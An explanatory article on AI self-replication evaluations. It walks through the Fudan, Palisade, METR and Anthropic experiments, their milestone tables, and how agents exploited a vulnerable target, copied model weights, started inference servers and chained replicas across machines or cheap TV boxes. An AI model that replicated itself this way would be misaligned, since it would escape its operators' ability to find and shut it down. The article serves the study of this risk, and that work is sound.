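# What a self-replication result measures: the model, the scaffold, the access it was given or its instructions

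## What a replication evaluation tests

A replication evaluation tests whether an AI system can set up a running copy of itself on another computer, or carry out the steps this would take. AI developers, government institutes and independent researchers have run such tests. The worry is that people could lose control of a system that copies itself. A company can switch off a system that runs on its own servers, but if copies run on many machines with different owners, someone has to find and disable every copy.

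A language model on its own is a large file of numbers and cannot copy anything. To test replication, researchers connect the model to other software, give it access to certain machines and tell it what to do. The result describes how this whole setup performs.

### One run of an agent

Suppose someone asks an AI agent to summarise a text file. The instruction first reaches the scaffold, the program around the model (sometimes called a harness). The scaffold writes a prompt containing the instruction and a list of actions the model can take, then sends the prompt to the inference server, the program and hardware that run the model. The server computes a reply using the model weights, the file of numbers learned in training. The reply is only text, but it can include a command, in this case one that prints the file. The scaffold finds and runs the command, adds the command and its output to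 the prompt, and sends the longer prompt back to the model, whose next reply can be the summary.

Kinniment, Sato and colleagues described this loop in 2023 in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, and the agents in later replication tests work in the same basic way. What happens in the loop depends on the weights, the scaffold, the instructions and the agent's access, meaning the tools, credentials, files and machines it can use. An agent system is all of these running together. The developer is the organisation that trained the model. The operator runs the agent system, gives it instructions and access, and may have no connection with the developer.

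In *SOCK*, a benchmark for self-replication, Raizada, Chavarria and colleagues (2025) point out that a language model cannot self-replicate in practice without tools. They conclude that evaluations should test an agent with tools rather than a bare chat model.

The parts of an agent system can also be in different places. In the 2023 tests, the models ran on OpenAI's and Anthropic's servers, while the agents' commands ran on a virtual machine (a computer simulated in software) that contained neither the weights nor the real scaffold. What "a copy of itself" would mean for such a system is unclear, so researchers have to decide which parts count.

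### The steps of replication

To replicate, an agent system must first get a machine. It might rent one or break into one, or the experimenters might provide it. Next it has to copy its files, called the payload, to that machine. If the payload includes the model's weights, they take up most of the space. The weights were about 119 gigabytes for one of the models used in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026). Then the system has to start an inference server on the new machine to run the model. Finally, it has to start the agent by launching the scaffold with an instruction, so that the loop begins again. The running copy is called a replica.

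A procedure for starting the inference server may work on one machine and fail on another, because machines differ in their processors, drivers and operating systems. Zhou and Freeman (2026), two researchers at Anthropic, tested this step on nine types of hardware in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*. A fairly small model, with 9 billion parameters (the learned numbers in the weights), got inference running on eight of them.

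An evaluation can count replication as successful at different points in the process. Air and colleagues, whose agents had to break into the target machine before copying anything, track eight milestones and count a run as a success once the replica answers requests. They separately evaluate a stricter criterion, whether the replica can then repeat the process against another machine. Some agents could also skip the middle steps. *Personality self-replicators*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, describes agents that need to copy only a few text files because they can rely on a model running elsewhere.

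### Capability and propensity

Air and colleagues split self-replication into capability, which is whether a system succeeds when it tries, and propensity, which is whether it tries at all. Propensity always depends on circumstances, so the useful measure is how often a system tries in a given situation. Most replication evaluations test capability. The agent receives instructions to replicate, or to do part of the job, so the results can't show how often it would do this unasked.

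RepliBench is a set of replication tests from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). According to AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, even a perfect score would not necessarily mean that a model could replicate, or that it would attempt to do so spontaneously. Air and colleagues note that AISI had reported no spontaneous attempts in its evaluations by the end of 2025, although measured capability had risen steeply.

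To test propensity, experimenters have to give the agent a task other than replication, make copying possible, and see what it does. One experiment in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) comes fairly close. The agent runs on Kubernetes, software that keeps a chosen number of copies of a program running across a group of machines, and it faces repeated threats of termination. The researchers record whether it checks the state of its service, forms the intent to counteract the loss, replicates, and completes the task, and how often it goes beyond three instances. But the task requires the agent to keep its service available, and making more copies is an ordinary way to do that, so the experiment only partly tests propensity. How often the agent exceeds three instances is probably the more telling measure, because the task does not call for the extra copies.

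Refusals, runs in which the model declines the task, blur the distinction further. If a model refuses half of its runs and succeeds in all the others, its success rate is 50% if refusals are counted and 100% if they are excluded, and studies differ on which they report. The 100% figure is closer to what "capability" means, while the 50% figure better describes what an operator would get by giving that model that instruction without trying to get round its refusals. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) chose to focus on capabilities in their review of the field, *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, and they concede that the distinction is sometimes difficult to make.

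### The 2023 report

The 2023 study by Kinniment and colleagues is where this line of testing began. They worked at ARC Evals, the evaluations team of the Alignment Research Center, which later became the independent organisation METR. Their subject was "autonomous replication and adaptation", or ARA. A system is capable of ARA, on their definition, to the extent that it can do all of the following without help:

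- make money;
- use money or other resources to obtain more computing power;
- install its own weights and scaffold on new systems, and improve itself;
- recognise when a strategy is failing and switch to another.

Only the third item is replication in the narrow sense. The definition does not require a system to steal its own weights from its developer, because the team wanted a threshold that would still be useful if the weights had already leaked. The same reasoning applies to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

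The team built four agents out of three models and three scaffolds. The models were the version of GPT-4 that OpenAI offered to customers in March 2023, a pre-release version of GPT-4, and Anthropic's Claude v1.3. The simplest scaffold let the model reason in writing and run commands. The other two also let the model hand subtasks to new agents with an empty history, or to an agent that browsed the web. These two differed from each other mainly in how they laid out the prompt.

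Each agent attempted 12 tasks, for a total of 48 runs. The easiest task was to find a password in a file system, and one of the hardest was to retrain a small language model to handle longer texts. Three tasks resembled parts of replication: setting up an open-source model on a rented server, writing a language-model agent, and ensuring the agent's own scaffold would restart after a shutdown. No task required an agent to copy itself from beginning to end.

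The agents completed only the easiest tasks. They often produced sensible plans and carried out many steps, but failed to recover when something went wrong. In the restart task, the agent built on Claude guessed wrongly where its scaffold was stored, then issued a command to stop the scaffold as a test. If the scaffold had been running on that machine, the agent would have shut itself down. An agent built on GPT-4 took more than a hundred actions in a simulated phishing exercise, but it researched a different person with the same name as its target and got stuck in a loop on a sign-up page. Kinniment and colleagues concluded that their agents were far from capable of autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA).

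That conclusion no longer describes current AI, but the limits they placed on it have held up better. They wrote that the results measured "the capabilities of the specific agents we created" and set no upper bound on the risk from a given model, since somebody might build a better scaffold around the same weights or train the weights further. Their own data may show the effect of further training. The released GPT-4, which OpenAI had fine-tuned to be more helpful and less harmful, completed three more tasks than the pre-release version.

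The experimenters also edited refusals out of the runs, because they wanted to test ability and not inclination. When a model wrote that it could not complete a task, a human overseer replaced the sentence with one in which it agreed to make a plan, and the model continued from there. The phishing run needed ten such edits, about 6% of the agent's actions. The edits contained no hints about how to do the task, so they are a reasonable way to isolate capability. But because of them, some of the results come from an agent system that no ordinary user of GPT-4 or Claude had in 2023.

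### Separate steps and whole runs

The 12 tasks of 2023 were step tests. Each started afresh, so failure in one did not affect the next. RepliBench is the main later example of this approach. Its tasks fall into four domains: obtaining resources, exfiltrating weights (getting them out of where they are stored), deploying onto new computing hardware, and persisting there. The tasks include passing the identity checks that financial services require and buying computing power from a cloud provider.

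In 2025 Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, scored above 50% pass@10 on 15 of RepliBench's 20 task families. Pass@10 is a generous measure because a task counts as passed if at least one of ten attempts succeeds. If each attempt has the same independent chance *p* of success, the chance of passing is 1 − (1 − *p*)^10, which reaches 50% when *p* is only about 6.7%, or one in fifteen.

This is a sensible way to find out whether an ability is present, but a poor way to predict whether a sequence of steps would work. If each of four steps had a 6.7% chance of success and allowed a single attempt, all four would succeed about once in 50,000 tries. That figure is deliberately pessimistic, because many of Claude's scores may have been well above 50% and an agent can often retry a failed step. But even at 80% per step, all four would succeed only 41% of the time without retries.

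Averages across steps raise a similar problem. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* tracks 11 of the 20 RepliBench evaluations over time. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models had passed 60%. But the leading models did best at obtaining money and computing power, and struggled to replicate onto a new machine and keep access to it. Replication requires every step, so a model's weakest step matters more than its average. AISI adds that the tasks are simplified versions of what a system would face outside the laboratory.

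SOCK, the benchmark by Raizada and colleagues, is a more extreme case, also made up of separate tasks, five in all. The task closest to replication requires the agent to place a copy of its code in a neighbouring container (a sealed-off software environment) and report where the copy is, but the copy doesn't have to run. The eight models passed 26 of 40 attempts (65%), which is good evidence that they could handle files and processes in 2025 but rather little evidence that they could produce a working replica.

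Step tests are better at ruling out a capability than at confirming it. Kinniment and colleagues chose tasks they thought were easier than ARA, so an agent that failed most of them could hardly have managed ARA itself, but one that passed them all might still have failed at it.

An end-to-end test requires a model to complete the entire sequence in one run. Air and colleagues ran such tests on several models. In October 2026, Zhou and Freeman reported that models of 30 billion parameters and under could already complete many of the individual steps but made mistakes when putting them together. GLM-5.2, a larger open-weight model, completed the whole sequence. According to 华尔街见闻's *Claude团队又搞事*, a Chinese news report, GLM-5.2 had to spread an 8-billion-parameter model across eight machines in an isolated network. It reached all eight in four runs out of five, and seven in the other. The Straits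 Times noted in *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres* that the tests were simplified, with some security steps left out. The results show that a current model can complete the whole sequence, but they are much weaker evidence of how it would perform against defended machines.

Uuk and colleagues rated the evidence on autonomous replication "speculative", the lowest label on their scale, because the two studies they assessed had conflicting results. The label grades the quality of evidence and doesn't estimate probability. They stopped adding studies in August 2025, before either of these end-to-end experiments appeared. The same method would probably give a firmer answer today, at least for capability in simplified settings.

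GLM-5.2's four complete runs out of five depended on its weights, the scaffold that fed it prompts and executed its commands, a network that the researchers had made easier to get into, and an instruction to spread. Changing any of these could have changed the count, so the success rate alone does not show how much each contributed.

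## What changes when only the model is swapped

The most direct way to measure the model's contribution is to change the model and keep the scaffold, access and instructions the same. Two groups have done this with tests of the whole replication process. A group at Fudan University in Shanghai tested 32 models in one scaffold in 2025. Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, tested ten models in 2026, six of which shared a scaffold. Success rates varied widely between models in both experiments.

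### Thirty-two models in one scaffold

In *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025), Pan, Dai and colleagues at Fudan define self-replication as an AI system creating a separate, running copy of all of itself on a device it can access. The copy must be able to do everything the original can, and must keep working if the original stops. They therefore tested open-weight models, because a copy of an agent built on an API model would still depend on the provider's server.

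The models came from Microsoft, Google, Meta, Mistral, Alibaba, DeepSeek and other developers, and ranged from 1.7 billion to 123 billion parameters. At each step, a general-purpose scaffold prompted the model to describe the situation, note what was missing, record what it had learned, plan three steps ahead and choose an action. The model could run a command, read the output of a program already running, or declare the task finished.

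The agent started in one container, with its own files and an instruction to replicate itself as a new running instance in a second container. It received a login for a service that would create the second container, so it didn't have to break into anything. It had to work out for itself how to request the container, copy its weights and code there, install software, start the inference server and start the new agent. The researchers had deliberately left some necessary packages off the list of required software.

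A trial counted as a success if the inference server and the agent were both running in the second container and the new agent answered a greeting from a tester. Models with more than 30 billion parameters had two hours and the others had 40 minutes, mainly because larger files take longer to copy.

Eleven of the 32 models succeeded in at least one of their ten trials. (A few passages in the paper give nine, but the abstract and main results give eleven.) Mistral-Large-Instruct-2411, with 123 billion parameters, and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, with about a quarter as many, tied for the highest success rate, at seven in ten. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, which can run on a mid-range personal computer, succeeded three times.

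With only ten trials per model, the difference between the 14-billion and 32-billion-parameter Qwen models could be luck. A 95% confidence interval, the range of true success rates that fit a result reasonably well, runs from about 40% to 89% for seven successes in ten and from about 11% to 60% for three in ten. These intervals use the Wilson method, which suits small samples. If both models had a true success rate of 50%, a gap of four or more successes would still appear about 12% of the time.

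The same goes for the 21 models that never succeeded. Zero successes in ten trials is consistent with any true success rate up to about 28%, and a model that succeeds 10% of the time would fail all ten trials about a third of the time. Eleven of the 32 models succeeded in these trials, but the number able to do so was probably higher.

### General capability and success

The group compared success rates with scores on LiveBench, a public benchmark that covers coding, data analysis, mathematics, language, instruction following and reasoning. The correlation was *r* = 0.694, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. The square of this is 0.48, so general capability, as measured by LiveBench, is associated with about half of the variation in success rates. Some of the rest must be noise, because each model had only ten trials.

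No model with an average LiveBench score below 39 succeeded, and Pan and colleagues describe the ability as emerging above that score. A sharp threshold is hard to establish from so few trials, because a success rate that rises gradually from zero would also produce a run of failures followed by scattered successes. Pan and colleagues also report slightly higher correlations for language (0.709) and coding (0.695) than for the other areas. With 32 models, a measured correlation of about 0.7 is compatible with a true one from about 0.46 to 0.84, so this ranking has little meaning.

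It is also hard to tell which property of the models matters. Models with higher scores tended to be larger and newer, and many could handle longer prompts. Some of the weaker models could take in only 4,000 to 8,000 tokens (pieces of words) at a time, against 128,000 for most of the larger ones. When a run's history grew too long, the scaffold dropped the oldest part, so a model with a short limit would lose track of its earlier steps sooner, even if it reasoned equally well.

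Comparisons within one family of models avoid some of these problems. Meta's Llama3.3-70B and Llama3.1-70B have the same number of parameters and the same limit on prompt length, and Meta released them less than five months apart. The newer model completed 32% more of the intermediate steps on average and needed 18% fewer calls to the model to replicate. The difference presumably comes from training. Size didn't always help, since Qwen2.5-32B needed 5.5 fewer calls on average than Qwen2.5-72B.

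The logs give a better idea of what the stronger models did differently. The researchers went through the runs by hand and marked each obstacle, such as missing software or a command that didn't fit the situation, and whether the agent got past it. Llama3.3-70B overcame about 90% of its obstacles. Mistral-Large-Instruct-2411 overcame about twice the share that Mistral-Nemo did. Mistral-Nemo is a tenth of its size and never replicated.

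In one successful run, Mistral-Large at first could not start the inference server because the system couldn't find the program the model had called. It corrected a setting and tried again, but got a second error because it had guessed the wrong file. It read that file to see why, then searched the project and found the right one. Kinniment and colleagues' 2023 agents usually got stuck on this kind of problem. The ability to recover from errors plausibly explains much of the difference between models in the Fudan results.

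Swapping the model in this experiment also changed the task slightly. Each system copied its own weights, so a larger model had a larger payload, and the time limit depended on size. An earlier experiment by the same group, *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (2024), used an easier task, in which an agent built on Qwen2.5-72B had to start a second instance on the machine where it was already running. Comparing its success rate with the 2025 figures would mix the effect of the model with the effect of the easier task.

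### Ten models against the same target

Air and colleagues at Palisade gave their agents less to start with. Each run began with two containers on a server with graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run large models. One container was for the agent, and the other ran a web application with one planted security flaw and no further defences. The agent had to find the flaw, use it to gain full control of the second container, and set up a payload there. For the Claude and GPT models, whose weights stay with their providers, the payload was a Qwen model and its scaffold.

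Four of the team's eight milestones cover taking over the target, and four cover setting up the replica. The setup ends when the replica answers requests. The table shows how many runs reached the last takeover milestone and each of the last three setup milestones. It leaves out refusals.

| Model | Runs without refusal | Full control of target | Weights copied | Server started | Replica responding |
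|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 36 | 36 | 8 | 4 | 2 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 37 | 32 | 26 | 6 (16%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 35 | 35 | 34 | 29 (81%) |
| GPT-5 | 47 | 45 | 20 | 0 | 0 (0%) |
| GPT-5.1 | 85 | 77 | 22 | 1 | 0 (0%) |
| GPT-5.4 | 36 | 34 | 29 | 12 | 12 (33%) |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 47 | 30 | 9 | 9 | 9 (19%) |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 25 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 (0%) |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 31 | 25 | 4 | 4 | 4 (13%) |
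| Qwen3.6-27B | 48 | 28 | 27 | 16 | 16 (33%) |

Anthropic released Opus 4 in May 2025 and Opus 4.6 in February 2026, so the rise from 6% to 81% took nine months. The samples are larger than Fudan's, so the 95% intervals are narrower: about 2% to 18% for Opus 4, 8% to 31% for Opus 4.5 and 65% to 90% for Opus 4.6. The first two overlap, and the overall success rates don't establish whether Opus 4.5 was better than Opus 4, but the jump to Opus 4.6 is far too large to be due to chance.

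The GPT models improved later and by less. GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 produced no working replica in 132 combined runs. GPT-5.4 produced one in 12 of 36 runs (33%, with an interval of about 20% to 50%).

### Where the runs stopped

The milestones show that the newer Claude models improved at the steps after the takeover. Opus 4 already gained full control of the target in every run, but it copied the weights in only 8 of 36.

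Opus 4.5 had largely solved that problem. It copied the weights in 32 of 37 runs. That improvement is too large to be luck, though the rise in the final success rate, from 6% to 16%, might be. It started an inference server in 26 runs, but only 6 of those servers answered requests. The final rates alone therefore don't show most of the progress between these two models.

Opus 4.6 got a response from 29 of the 34 servers it started, or 85%. Opus 4.5 started a server in 70% of its runs but succeeded in only 16%. If its servers had responded as often as Opus 4.6's did, it would have succeeded in about 60% of its runs. If Opus 4.6's servers had responded only as often as Opus 4.5's did, it would have succeeded in about 22%. By these rough estimates, the last step, getting a response from a started server, accounts for between two thirds and nine tenths of the difference between the two models'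 success rates.

The milestone counts don't show why so many of Opus 4.5's servers gave no answer. A server that runs out of memory would look the same in the table as one that is still loading when the run ends, but a longer time limit would fix only the second.

GPT-5.4's main difficulty came one step earlier, in starting a server. It copied the weights in 29 runs but started a server in only 12 of them, though each of those servers responded. GPT-5 copied the weights in 20 runs and never started a server.

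These profiles illustrate why UK AISI doesn't claim that success on all of RepliBench's separate tasks guarantees end-to-end replication. Opus 4.5 would have looked strong in separate tests of taking over the target, copying the weights and starting a server, but it failed in 31 of 37 complete runs.

The takeover was so easy that it didn't separate the Claude and GPT models. The target had one simple flaw, and all six models gained full control in at least 90% of their compliant runs. The table therefore can't show whether Opus 4.6 is also better than Opus 4 at breaking into machines, and against defended targets the takeover might well be where the models differ most. The weaker Qwen models did have trouble. Qwen3.5-35B gained control in 9 of 25 runs, and its successor, Qwen3.6-35B, in 25 of 31.

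### Comparisons that isolate the model

The three Claude models are the cleanest comparison in either experiment. They ran in the same scaffold, which offered a single tool for running commands and approved every command automatically. One agent did the whole job. All three models had the same target and the same set of seven introductions to the task. The payload was also identical, so unlike in the Fudan experiment, changing the model didn't change the size of the files to copy.

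Two small uncertainties remain. If a model refuses more often under some introductions than others, leaving out refusals changes the mix of prompts behind its success rate. This is unlikely to explain the Claude result, because the rates would still be 6%, 14% and 72% if refusals counted as failures. It is a bigger concern for GPT-5.4, which refused more than half of its runs. Also, an API model comes with whatever software its provider runs around the weights, so the researchers swapped one version of a provider's service for a newer one, not just the weights. New weights are still by far the most likely reason for such a large change.

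Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 also shared the scaffold, payload and target, so the gap between 81% and 33% is also a difference between models. This comparison further assumes that the scaffold suited both equally well, which may not hold because a scaffold can happen to match how one developer trains its models to use tools.

Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3.6-35B are another good pair to compare because they have the same number of parameters and used the same scaffold on the same type of hardware. The newer model succeeded in 4 of 31 runs and the older one in none of 25, a difference that could be chance. The newer model also gained control of the target in 81% of runs, up from 36% for the older one, which is much better evidence that its weights were more capable.

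With the same scaffold and hardware, Qwen3.6-27B did better than the larger Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, at 33% against 13%. The larger model uses only about 3 billion of its parameters for each token (the "A3B" in its name), while the 27-billion model uses all of them. That might explain the result, but the intervals overlap and the two models differ in other ways.

The most eye-catching result in the study is a tie. Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight model, succeeded in 16 of 48 runs and GPT-5.4 in 12 of 36, exactly one third each. Air and colleagues write that the smaller model "already matches" GPT-5.4. As a statement about two agent systems that is correct, but it doesn't show that the two models are equally capable, because almost everything around them differed:

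- GPT-5.4 ran in Palisade's own scaffold, and Qwen3.6-27B in Qwen Code CLI, a publicly available one.
- GPT-5.4 worked as a single agent. Qwen3.6-27B took over the target and then started a second agent to set up the replica.
- GPT-5.4 had to install a Qwen model with 122 billion parameters. Qwen3.6-27B copied its own weights, which take up much less space.
- The instructions differed as well. Qwen's prompt also told it to start an agent on the new machine that would go on to the next target.

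The milestones show that the two systems reached the same rate in different ways. GPT-5.4 gained control of the target in 94% of its compliant runs and Qwen3.6-27B in 58%. Once in control, Qwen completed the job 57% of the time and GPT-5.4 only 35%. Qwen's advantage in the second half may have come from the smaller payload, the separate agent or the weights. The experiment doesn't show which. To find out, someone would have to run both models in the same scaffold, with the same payload and instructions.

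For the same reason, the 19% that Qwen3.5-122B achieved does not show that its weights were better than those of Opus 4 or GPT-5, which scored lower in a different scaffold. Its score also can't be compared directly with those of the smaller Qwen models, because the 122B model ran in a third scaffold, Codex CLI, and on more hardware.

### The same weights on several machines

Air and colleagues also tested whether a replica could continue the process. They rented four machines, in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. They put vulnerable applications on three of them, each with a different flaw, and started a Qwen3.6-27B agent on the fourth.

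The agent received one prompt. It took over the next machine, copied its weights, scaffold and prompt there, started the inference server and launched a new agent. That agent did the same to the third machine, and its copy did the same to the last one. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes without human intervention, and the researchers stopped it while the final replica was still functional.

The chain is good evidence that the replicas were complete, since each had to do everything the original had done. It doesn't give a success rate. If each of the three steps succeeded independently one time in three, the whole chain would succeed about once in 27 attempts. The researchers had also chosen machines with suitable hardware and arranged for each one to reach the next under the same name, so the copied prompt worked unchanged.

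A second version of the experiment, run in containers, does give success rates. The team saved each container that an agent had successfully set up and started another round from it, with a new target. Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in 9 of 47 compliant runs (19%) in the first round, 10 of 114 (9%) in the second and 6 of 94 (6%) in the third. Over the same rounds, the share of runs that gained full control of the target rose from 64% to 94% and then 96%.

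The weights were the same in every round, so the model can't have caused these changes. The targets differed, and from the second round on, the agent worked on a machine that another agent had set up. The result for one milestone can therefore differ by 30 percentage points without any change to the model, which is a good reason to distrust comparisons between models tested in different experiments.

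No single number of parameters marks the point where self-replication becomes possible. Zhou and Freeman tested models of up to 30 billion parameters, including Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma4-26B-A4B, and none of them completed the whole sequence. GLM-5.2 was the only open-weight model that did, according to Cybernews' *Self-replicating AI models could soon usurp your fridge, Anthropic warns*. Yet Qwen3.6-27B completed Palisade's sequence in a third of its compliant runs, and a model with about 14 billion parameters had completed Fudan's in 2025. These results are compatible because the models and tasks were different.

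### What the weights account for

Palisade tested Opus 4 and Opus 4.6 in the same scaffold, with the same access and instructions, and found success rates of 6% and 81%. The difference of 75 percentage points is therefore due to the change of model. Most of it came from copying large files and getting an inference server to work, which are ordinary engineering skills that developers train their models to have for other reasons. A developer who wanted a coding agent that couldn't self-replicate would have trouble separating that ability from those skills.

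The 81% itself can't be attributed to the model in the way the 75-point gap can. Any model would score zero without a scaffold, so the weights don't account for a fixed share of the result. The 75-point gap also holds only for the scaffold in which Palisade measured it. In a scaffold that checked the server and reported errors clearly, Opus 4.5 might have got many more of its 26 servers to answer, which would have narrowed the gap with Opus 4.6. In one that lost track of long runs, both models might have done badly.

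Zhou and Freeman expect small models to match GLM-5.2's current ability by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their historical rate. That projection is about better weights, but someone could reach the same level sooner by building a better scaffold around an existing small model.

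## Whose weights are copied

When Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in Palisade's test, the model that answered from the new machine was Qwen. Claude's own weights stayed on its provider's servers. In many replication evaluations, as in this one, one model carries out the task and a different, usually weaker, model ends up running on the new machine.

Pan and colleagues at Fudan compared whose weights were copied in their task and in three earlier ones. Kinniment and colleagues' agents had to install GPT-J, an open model from the research group EleutherAI. Google DeepMind's evaluation of Gemini 1.0 in April 2024 and OpenAI's evaluation of o1 that December both used Mistral-7B, an open model with about 7 billion parameters. DeepMind's task also included a scaffold, natbot, an open-source program that lets GPT-3 operate a web browser, while OpenAI's task had no scaffold to install. The Fudan agents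 had to install their own weights and scaffold. The table also includes the tests from 2026.

| Test | Model doing the work | Weights installed | Its own weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC Evals (now METR), 2023 | GPT-4, Claude v1.3 | GPT-J | No |
| Google DeepMind, 2024 | Gemini 1.0 | Mistral-7B | No |
| OpenAI, 2024 | o1 | Mistral-7B | No |
| Fudan, 2025 | 32 open-weight models | Each model's own | Yes |
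| Palisade, 2026 | Four Qwen models | Each model's own | Yes |
| Palisade, 2026 | Six Claude and GPT models | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | No |
| Anthropic, 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Llama 3.1 8B | No |

The tests marked "No" measured skill at installing a model. Self-replication requires that skill, so a model that fails such a test probably can't self-replicate. A pass is weaker evidence that a model can self-replicate, because the model it installs may be unable to install another. The smallest models that replicated in Fudan's trials had about 14 billion parameters, and none of the smaller ones succeeded in ten attempts. If Gemini had installed Mistral-7B and told it to continue replicating, the process would very likely have ended there.

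### Fudan's definition, condition by condition

Fudan's definition requires the system to create, without human help, a running copy that is separate from the original and has the same functionality. The group's trials met some of these conditions more fully than others.

"Running" was the easiest to check, and the trials tested it directly. A set of copied files that nobody had started would have failed.

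The second container had its own weights and inference server, so the replica was "separate" in software. But both containers were on one physical server, and switching it off would have stopped both the original and the replica. This hardly affects what the trials show about the models' skills, but it matters for loss of control, where the worry is about copies on machines with different owners. Palisade's chain across four rented machines is better evidence on that point.

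The test for "same functionality" was the weakest. The tester only sent the replica a greeting, which almost any chat model could answer, even one whose tools didn't work. Pan and colleagues rely instead on the copy being exact. That is reasonable, since identical weights and code should behave alike on similar hardware, but the original container had seven GPUs and the replica's had one. The original may not have needed all seven, but a replica with less memory might run more slowly or have to work with shorter prompts.

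A stricter check would give the replica the replication task itself. UK AISI's RepliBench includes such a task, Recursive Replication, which tests whether an agent can deploy copies of itself across a network and whether a copy can then do the same.

No human intervened once a trial had begun. Under the definition, a human may give the instruction, and the agent already has access to the target.

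Pan and colleagues insist on the same functionality because their replica could, in principle, replicate again. They say that the open models and simple agents installed in earlier tasks could not. That is true of a bare model and probably true of Mistral-7B with natbot, but a different model with a good scaffold might replicate, and some of Palisade's Qwen systems did. If the concern is a process that keeps going, the installed system matters because it may be able to repeat the process, even if it isn't an exact copy.

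### API models and substituted weights

An agent built on an API model has two ways to make something like a copy, and neither satisfies the definition. It can copy its scaffold to another machine and keep calling the same provider, as *Personality self-replicators* describes. The copy has the same functionality but isn't separate, because it stops when the provider's server does. That is why Pan and colleagues left API models out. Or the agent can install an open-weight model in place of its own, which makes a separate but different system. To make a copy that is both separate and functionally the same, the agent would have to copy its own weights off the provider's servers.

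Palisade's Claude and GPT agents copied a substitute model, Qwen3.5-122B, instead of their own weights. Air and colleagues themselves say that an agent capable of self-replication must copy its own weights and scaffold. By that standard, the 81% success rate for Opus 4.6 measures how often Claude breaks into an easy target and installs Qwen, rather than how often it self-replicates. The paper's abstract names Qwen as the payload, but a reader who sees only the chart of success rates could easily miss this.

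Palisade made the substitution to estimate the best that open-weight models might do once they are nearly as capable as today's leading models. Opus 4.6 has the skill to replicate but can't access its own weights. Qwen3.5-122B can, but it is less skilled. A future open-weight model as skilled as Opus 4.6 would have both the skill and the access. That is a good reason to run the test, which is probably the best available way to predict what open-weight models could do in a few months.

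The estimate depends on the size of that future model. Palisade ran Qwen3.5-122B on two GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory each. GLM-5.2 has 744 billion parameters and takes up more than a terabyte, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers*. Without compression, it would need at least 13 such GPUs just to hold the weights. A model of that size would take much longer to copy itself and would find far fewer machines able to run it. The 81% estimate is therefore likely to be too high for a large model, though a small model with the same skill would come closer to it.

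Some of Palisade's agents noticed that the Qwen model on their machine was also available on Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models, and downloaded it from there instead of copying the local weights. Nobody had suggested this, and Opus 4.6 did it most often. For a Qwen agent, the result would still be a replica, because the downloaded file is identical to the one it runs on. A parent agent with public weights may therefore need to send only its scaffold and prompt, since the new machine could download the weights itself.

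### Anthropic's October 2026 study

Zhou and Freeman, of Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, published a study on 12 October 2026 about a kind of worm, a program that spreads from computer to computer without human input. This one would carry a model's weights, or download them again, and run the model on the machines it captured. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 467*, describes a similar prototype by researchers at the University of Toronto and other institutions, which uses AI models to compromise computers and then runs inference on those computers' GPUs. Zhou and Freeman wanted to know whether a worm could do without data centres and run on cheap household devices, such as smart ovens and TV boxes.

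The parts of the process were tested separately. In one experiment, a model had to get inference running on unfamiliar hardware. The nine hardware types included machines as different as Apple computers, Google's specialised AI chips and Nvidia's small Jetson boards, and Qwen3.5-9B succeeded on eight of them.

In another experiment, the researchers ran Google's Gemma4-26B-A4B on 15 off-brand Android TV boxes that cost about $55 each. No single box had enough memory for the whole model, so the researchers divided its layers, which process text in sequence, among the boxes. According to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Anthropic alerte sur des IA capables de se copier seules* (2026), each box held two layers and passed its results to the next. Together they produced 0.39 tokens per second, or a 1,000-token reply in about 43 minutes. Zhou and Freeman estimate that at the boxes' speed, setting up inference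 on a new host would take Gemma 71 to 150 hours and Qwen3.5-9B 28 to 51 hours.

The replication test ran on eight machines in Google's cloud, each emulating an Android device, behind a firewall. Every device had an open port that required no login. An agent started on the network and had to find the other devices, transfer files to them and start an inference server on each. An agent running GLM-5.2 reached all eight devices in four of five trials. No other open-weight model in the test could complete the sequence on its own. The agents could also ask a larger model for help, but Tom's Hardware reports that the smaller models made no meaningful use of this option.

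GLM-5.2 ran on a separate server because it was far too big for the emulated devices. On each device it installed Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model with about a hundredth as many parameters. GLM-5.2 made all the decisions about spreading, so switching off its server would presumably have stopped the spread, just as it would for an agent built on an API model. The Llama servers could have kept running, but they probably couldn't have continued the spread. Llama 3.1 8B also never replicated in Fudan's trials of 32 models, where Llama3.3-70B completed 4.7 times as many of the intermediate steps, although those trials used a different task and scaffold.

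So the experiment doesn't meet Fudan's definition, because GLM-5.2 installed a much less capable system instead of a copy of itself.

Zhou and Freeman call their own result an upper bound on real-world success, because the devices had no login and so were trivial to get into. They also say that the smallest model able to complete the whole sequence is still too large for cheap devices to hold. They forecast that a capable model will soon fit, based on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure of general AI capability. If the index's historical trend continues, a model of about 30 billion parameters would match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026, though they call this a rough estimate.

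The forecast seems plausible for general capability. Applying it to replication also requires assuming that a small model that matches GLM-5.2 on the index would match it at this task. General capability was associated with only about half of the variation in success rates among Fudan's models, so two models with equal scores can have very different success rates.

The small model would also face a harder job than GLM-5.2 did. Llama 3.1 8B fitted on a single emulated device, but a model of Gemma's size would have to capture 15 TV boxes, put the right layers on each and keep them all connected. If each box had a 95% chance of working, all 15 would work on the first try only 46% of the time. Retries would help, but none of the experiments tested whether a model could do this.

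### The objections

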